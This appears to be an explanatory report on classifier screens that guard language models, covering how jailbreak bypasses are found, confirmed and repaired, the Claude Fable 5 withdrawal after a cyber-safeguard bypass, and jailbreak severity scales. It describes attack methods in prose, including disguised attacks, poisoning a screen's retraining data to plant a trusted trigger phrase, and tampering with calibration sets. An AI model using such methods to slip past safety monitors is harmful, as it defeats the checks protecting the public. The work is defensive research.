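Developers have many chances to make their own screen look good, even without meaning to. MTK's results depend partly on a seed, a number that controls the random choices made in building the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues compared about 50 seeds for each of four models and found that the published seed ranked first for three models and second for the fourth. They do not suggest a reason, but picking seeds at random would produce this result only about once in a million tries.

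Independent testers can remove some of this freedom by choosing the attacks and grading the answers themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation FAR.AI have all red-teamed versions of Anthropic's system. But Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in their acknowledgements and give no separate results, so outsiders cannot compare the testers' findings with the company's. Publishing the hours spent, the access given and the number of serious weaknesses found would reveal little to attackers.

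A shared benchmark for screens that companies intend to deploy would have to report:

- the written policy, and how often human labellers agreed when applying it
- the versions of the screen and target model, and the data used to set the threshold
- the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, with its margin of error, and a separate rate for harmless requests that look dangerous
- detection at several fixed false alarm rates, including 0.1% or lower, for each kind of attack and each language
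- detection on attacks that the target model would otherwise have answered
- the number of different harmful requests and techniques, as well as the number of prompts
- how often the judge agreed with people on both harmful and harmless answers
- results against attackers who could adapt to the screen, with the time they spent

Publishing all the test prompts would let developers train on them and give attackers working jailbreaks. A neutral body would have to keep some of the prompts secret and replace them regularly. Government institutes seem best placed to do this for prompts about weapons, because they can employ people with the necessary expertise and security clearance. Developers would declare their threshold before the test and could not adjust it afterwards.

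## How is a screen repaired after someone gets past it?

Developers usually repair a screen by turning a reported bypass into many similar examples, retraining the screen on them, and checking that the new version does not block too much harmless work. In a 2024 experiment, one example of each attack was enough to stop most of its close variants. The best-known repair of a live screen came in June 2026, after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 over a reported bypass. Anthropic's new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding work.

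### What a caught attack can teach

Wu and colleagues' 2024 proposal to train the target model on caught attacks would not improve the screen, which has to learn from attacks that got past it. Since attackers will keep finding these, an operator needs a routine for handling them:

1. Discover the bypass through red-teaming, a bounty or monitoring.
2. Confirm that it works and that the answers are harmful.
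3. Grade how serious it is, to decide how fast to act.
4. Generate variants of the attack.
5. Retrain the screen, the target model or both.
6. Test the new version on old attacks and on harmless traffic.
7. Release it, keeping the old version in case something goes wrong.

Bounty programmes help uncover bypasses by rewarding people who report them. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform that collects security reports for companies, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. A bounty competes with the finder's other uses for the technique. Selling it to 500 criminals for $20 each would bring in $10,000, well below the top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 in Anthropic's earlier bounty campaigns on weapons. But a group that wants the technique for its own attacks has little reason to give it up for any amount a bounty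 would pay.

Operators can also automate the search for failures. A 2026 SecWest talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes using agents to continuously invent attacks, wrap them in several layers of disguise and try them on a live screen, because real attacks arrive too rarely to supply a steady flow of failures. The agents found attacks that the screen had confidently passed and harmless requests it had wrongly blocked. They also produced so many supposed findings that sorting the real from the false became a problem.

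Confirming a finding means checking both the user's request and the model's response. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend scoring the two separately, so a dangerous request that gets a vague answer counts as a less serious finding than one that gets a working attack.

An unreliable bypass takes many tries to confirm. If a technique works once in 50 tries, a tester needs about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing it work again.

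### Learning from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rapid Response* that developers should aim to block whole classes of jailbreak soon after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a perfect defence. They mainly relied on proliferation, in which a language model writes many more attacks like the one observed. They compared five ways of using the generated attacks, and fine-tuning a classifier that checks requests worked best. With only one observed example of each attack strategy, this method cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on less similar ones.

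If an attack originally worked 48% of the time, a 240-fold cut would lower its success rate to 0.2%, and a 15-fold cut would lower it to 3.2%. At 3.2%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. This kind of repair should work well against people who copy a published technique, and less well against people who understand it and change it.

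The classifier needs the variants because a single example gives it little information about which features make a request harmful. A disguised request for malware has a subject, a disguise and incidental wording, and any of these could explain the label "harmful". Variants that change the subject and wording show that the label doesn't depend on them. Peng and colleagues found that the number of variants and the quality of the model writing them greatly affected the result.

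Evidence since then comes mostly from practice. Bolloju's team started with no observed attacks. It generated harmful prompts across a structured list of goals and disguises, used an automated judge to check the labels, and trained its first classifier on the result. The method is useful, but the talk's abstract gives no detection rates to compare with those from 2024. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Fable 5 applies to a single technique.

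### Which part to repair

Retraining the screen is usually easier than retraining the target model, because the screen has only one job. Changing the target could affect anything it does, and would require resetting the threshold of any probe that reads it. Training the target is still worthwhile, since its own refusals are the only protection left when the screen misses an attack.

Either kind of retraining takes time, so the operator may need a stopgap:

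| Stopgap | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Block a text pattern found in the attack | A small rewording gets around it |
| Add the attack to a prompted screen's instructions | Works only for screens that read instructions |
| Lower the threshold | Causes more false alarms on unrelated requests |
| Send the whole subject to a weaker model | Everyone who works on that subject gets worse answers |

### How a repair can make things worse

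A repair can fit the reported technique too narrowly, so that the screen blocks little beyond the original wording. Testing the repair only on that technique would hide the problem. A repair can also be too broad. If every role-play prompt in the new training data is harmful, the screen may learn to treat all role play as harmful. The obvious remedy is to pair each attack with a harmless request that uses the same technique. HaloGuard's developers did something similar with translations after their screen had learned to treat Chinese script as a sign of harm.

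Proliferation also multiplies wrong labels. Suppose reviewers confirm 100 reports, five of them wrongly, and each report is expanded into 1,000 variants. The screen then learns from 5,000 wrong examples, all grouped around five kinds of harmless request. This is a realistic worry because, in one study, people agreed with only 22% of the "harmful" labels an automated judge gave to answers. Having an expert spend a few minutes on each report would be little work by comparison.

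An attacker might plant bad training data. They could submit fake jailbreaks full of phrases that ordinary customers use, hoping the retrained screen will block those customers. More dangerously, they could create a blind spot by sending many harmless requests that contain an unusual phrase, getting them flagged, and appealing the decisions. If the operator adds the successful appeals to the training data, the screen may learn that the phrase signals safety, and the attacker can later attach it to a harmful request.

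The more automatic the repair loop is, the more exposed it is to tampered data. In Shire and Kim's experiment, tampering with 1% of the prompts in a calibration set nearly disabled a probe, so a small amount of contamination can be enough when the operator trusts the data completely. Operators can limit the number of examples from any one account, keep user reports out of the data used to set the threshold, and test whether adding common phrases from the new data to prompts changes the screen's verdicts.

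Bolloju's loop releases a new version only if it still catches enough attacks and keeps false alarms within a set limit. This test should include the attacks that prompted all earlier repairs, because training on new examples can make a model worse at handling old ones.

Checking the false-alarm budget takes fewer messages if both versions of the screen run on the same stored traffic. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 0.05% to 0.06% with two separate samples would take more than 800,000 messages for each version. But if the new screen flags everything the old one did, plus one more harmless message in 10,000, then running both on the same 80,000 messages should produce about eight new flags and no removed ones, a split that would rarely occur by chance.

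The budget also has to cover repeated repairs. If each repair raises the false-alarm rate by 5%, twenty repairs will multiply it by about 2.7, even though each increase looked acceptable on its own.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, soon found a way past Fable's cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that the cyber abilities of every leading company's models were a concern.

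On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models, and then imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes the directive as unprecedented. Even some supporters of export controls on AI thought the directive was badly designed. In The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California points out that it stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research.

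The government lifted the restrictions in stages. In a letter of 26 June, it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. In the letter lifting the controls, quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models".

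### Two accounts of the risk

Anthropic says that the bypass led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When the company gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the bypass reached only the safety margin, where the screen blocks work that is probably harmless.

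The government thought the bypass was much more serious. Anthropic made the comparison with other models at the time, but Fortune (2026) reports that officials maintained the bypass "unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities". A senior White House official said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to a Politico report relayed by We Got This Covered. According to CyberScoop, the government reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too.

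Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic on severity. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw a copy of the findings, said they did not involve mass exploitation of the model, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos argued in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. But Stamos also acknowledged that a demonstration can give an attacker a blueprint.

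The officials were right that adversaries could probably find a bypass that Amazon's researchers had found in days. How much that mattered depended on what the bypass let them do, and on that question Anthropic's evidence is stronger, though incomplete. Reproducing a known result is often easier than finding it, and Anthropic does not report how many attempts the other models needed or how much they were told. A blind test, in which independent experts gave all the models new software and compared the results, would have been more convincing.

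The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic was willing to fix the problem. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the bypass minor and refused to fix it (Semafor, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A senior official told Politico that the controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted by IAPP). A senior official also blamed the company's attitude to the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). But a source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the demand came without warning and with a 90-minute deadline.

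Ninety minutes is enough time for a stopgap, such as sending all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, but far too little to collect variants, retrain a classifier and measure its false alarms.

### What the repair achieved

Over about the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to train a classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. It now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it fails, Anthropic says, the answer may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The level of detail matters because a miss rate below 1% will not stop an attacker who keeps retrying. Anthropic gives no block rate for modified versions of the technique, which would be a better measure of how well the repair generalises.

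The company also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, testers in the same department that imposed the controls considered even the original safeguards strong.

The repair caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many. This was predictable, since Willison had quoted a warning that nobody could remove the disputed behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the fixes. In effect, the government and the company had disagreed about how to label that behaviour, and the repair trained the screen on the stricter label. This affected defenders whose ordinary work resembled the reported behaviour, at least until Anthropic narrowed its cyber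 screens in September.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of any agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. In July 2026 it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

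| Axis | What it measures | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output that speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack it works on | One technique that works on many tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Success within one or two tries |
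| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | A technique that is already public |

Capability gain is about skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation is about skill in using language models. A jailbreak can therefore help expert hackers a great deal and still score low on ease of weaponisation if only someone very good at prompting can make it work.

The grader adds up the scores to get one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

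Graders cannot lower the calculated severity level, but they can raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger, for example because the jailbreak will take a long time to fix or becomes much worse when combined with another. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

Anthropic's main worked example uses Log4Shell, a real and very serious flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. It supposes that a jailbreak makes a model find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could. The capability gain is large, so the grader then scores the other axes. A technique that worked only on Log4Shell would get zero for breadth, which would lower the total. But graders could then raise the level, because a new critical flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons to do so.

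The same jailbreak today would score CJS-0, even though the model does exactly the same thing, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains no capability. Scoring stops when the capability gain is zero, whatever the other axes would have been.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) includes two other published examples, one from each end of the scale. The highest rating, CJS-4, goes to a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. The lowest, CJS-0, goes to a textbook example of SQL injection, which means slipping database commands into a website's input.

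### Would the scale have settled the dispute?

The scale probably wouldn't have settled the dispute. If every model Anthropic tested could do what Fable 5 did, the capability gain was zero or close to it, and the bypass that took the model offline would have rated CJS-0 or perhaps CJS-1. Officials who believed it unlocked dangerous abilities would have scored it higher on the same axis. The scale would have had some value in helping both sides see exactly what they disagreed about, but someone would still have had to run the comparison.

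For the same reason, the ban on lowering a score protects less than it seems to. A company can't reduce the final level, but if it grades its own model, it also chooses the four scores that go into it, and a zero for capability gain ends the process. The rule could be much stronger if an independent tester scored capability gain.

Measuring a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to existing tools also means that its severity falls whenever a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an openly available Chinese model, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 that offered the same help would now rate lower than it would have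 in June. Rating jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding which screen to repair first, since blocking one source achieves little when another is freely available, but it is a poor guide to the total danger the public faces.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects that the scale ignores where a model is running. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot but an emergency in an agent with access to a company's servers. CVSS has the same gap. The article cites research finding that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, and notes that the US government has stopped basing its repair deadlines on those scores. It also doubts that people will trust a scale maintained by the companies it grades, and would prefer that an organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit software security group, maintain it. OWASP has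 its own scoring system for AI flaws, which the article's author helped to found.

Other scales weigh different things. 0DIN, which buys reports of jailbreaks, scores them from 0 to 10 in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors affected + 0.15 × models affected + 0.3 × flexibility across subjects + 0.3 × danger of the output)

Each term is a fraction between 0 and 1. A technique that works on every vendor's models and every subject, with output rated 0.5 for danger, scores 8.5. If it works on only one in five vendors and one in five models, it scores 5.3. Both could be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale if the output were freely available elsewhere. 0DIN's score seems more useful for judging how widely a technique spreads, and Anthropic's for judging how much a particular repair would achieve.

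In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A shared industry scale would be better than a different one for each company, but it would not answer the objection that developers are assessing their own work.

### How fast, and for how long?

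Two numbers largely determine how much protection a repair loop gives: how long attackers can use a bypass before the operator fixes it (R), and how long the repaired screen then holds before they find another (L). If bypasses come one after another, the share of time in which one is open is:

R ÷ (R + L)

| Time until repair | Time until the next bypass | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 30 days | 25% |
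| 2 days | 30 days | 6% |
| 10 days | 90 days | 10% |

In this example, repairing five times faster helps more than making each repair last three times longer. But real values for R and L are hard to find. In the Fable 5 case, about three weeks passed between Amazon's discovery and the new classifier's release, but that includes negotiations with the government, and the model was offline for most of that time. Anthropic has not said how long its classifier worked before someone adapted the technique to get past it.

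Developers could measure R by recording when they received each report, confirmed it, put a stopgap in place and released the retrained screen. They could publish the median and slowest times without revealing anything about the attacks. They would still have to estimate how long attackers had been using a bypass before anyone reported it, for example by searching stored traffic for earlier uses.

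Measuring how well a repair generalises beyond the examples used to make it would take an experiment. Researchers could show a working bypass to two groups of red-teamers, then ask one group to revive it against the repaired screen and the other to find an entirely new one. If reviving the old bypass took an hour and finding a new one took thirty, the repair would have generalised very little.
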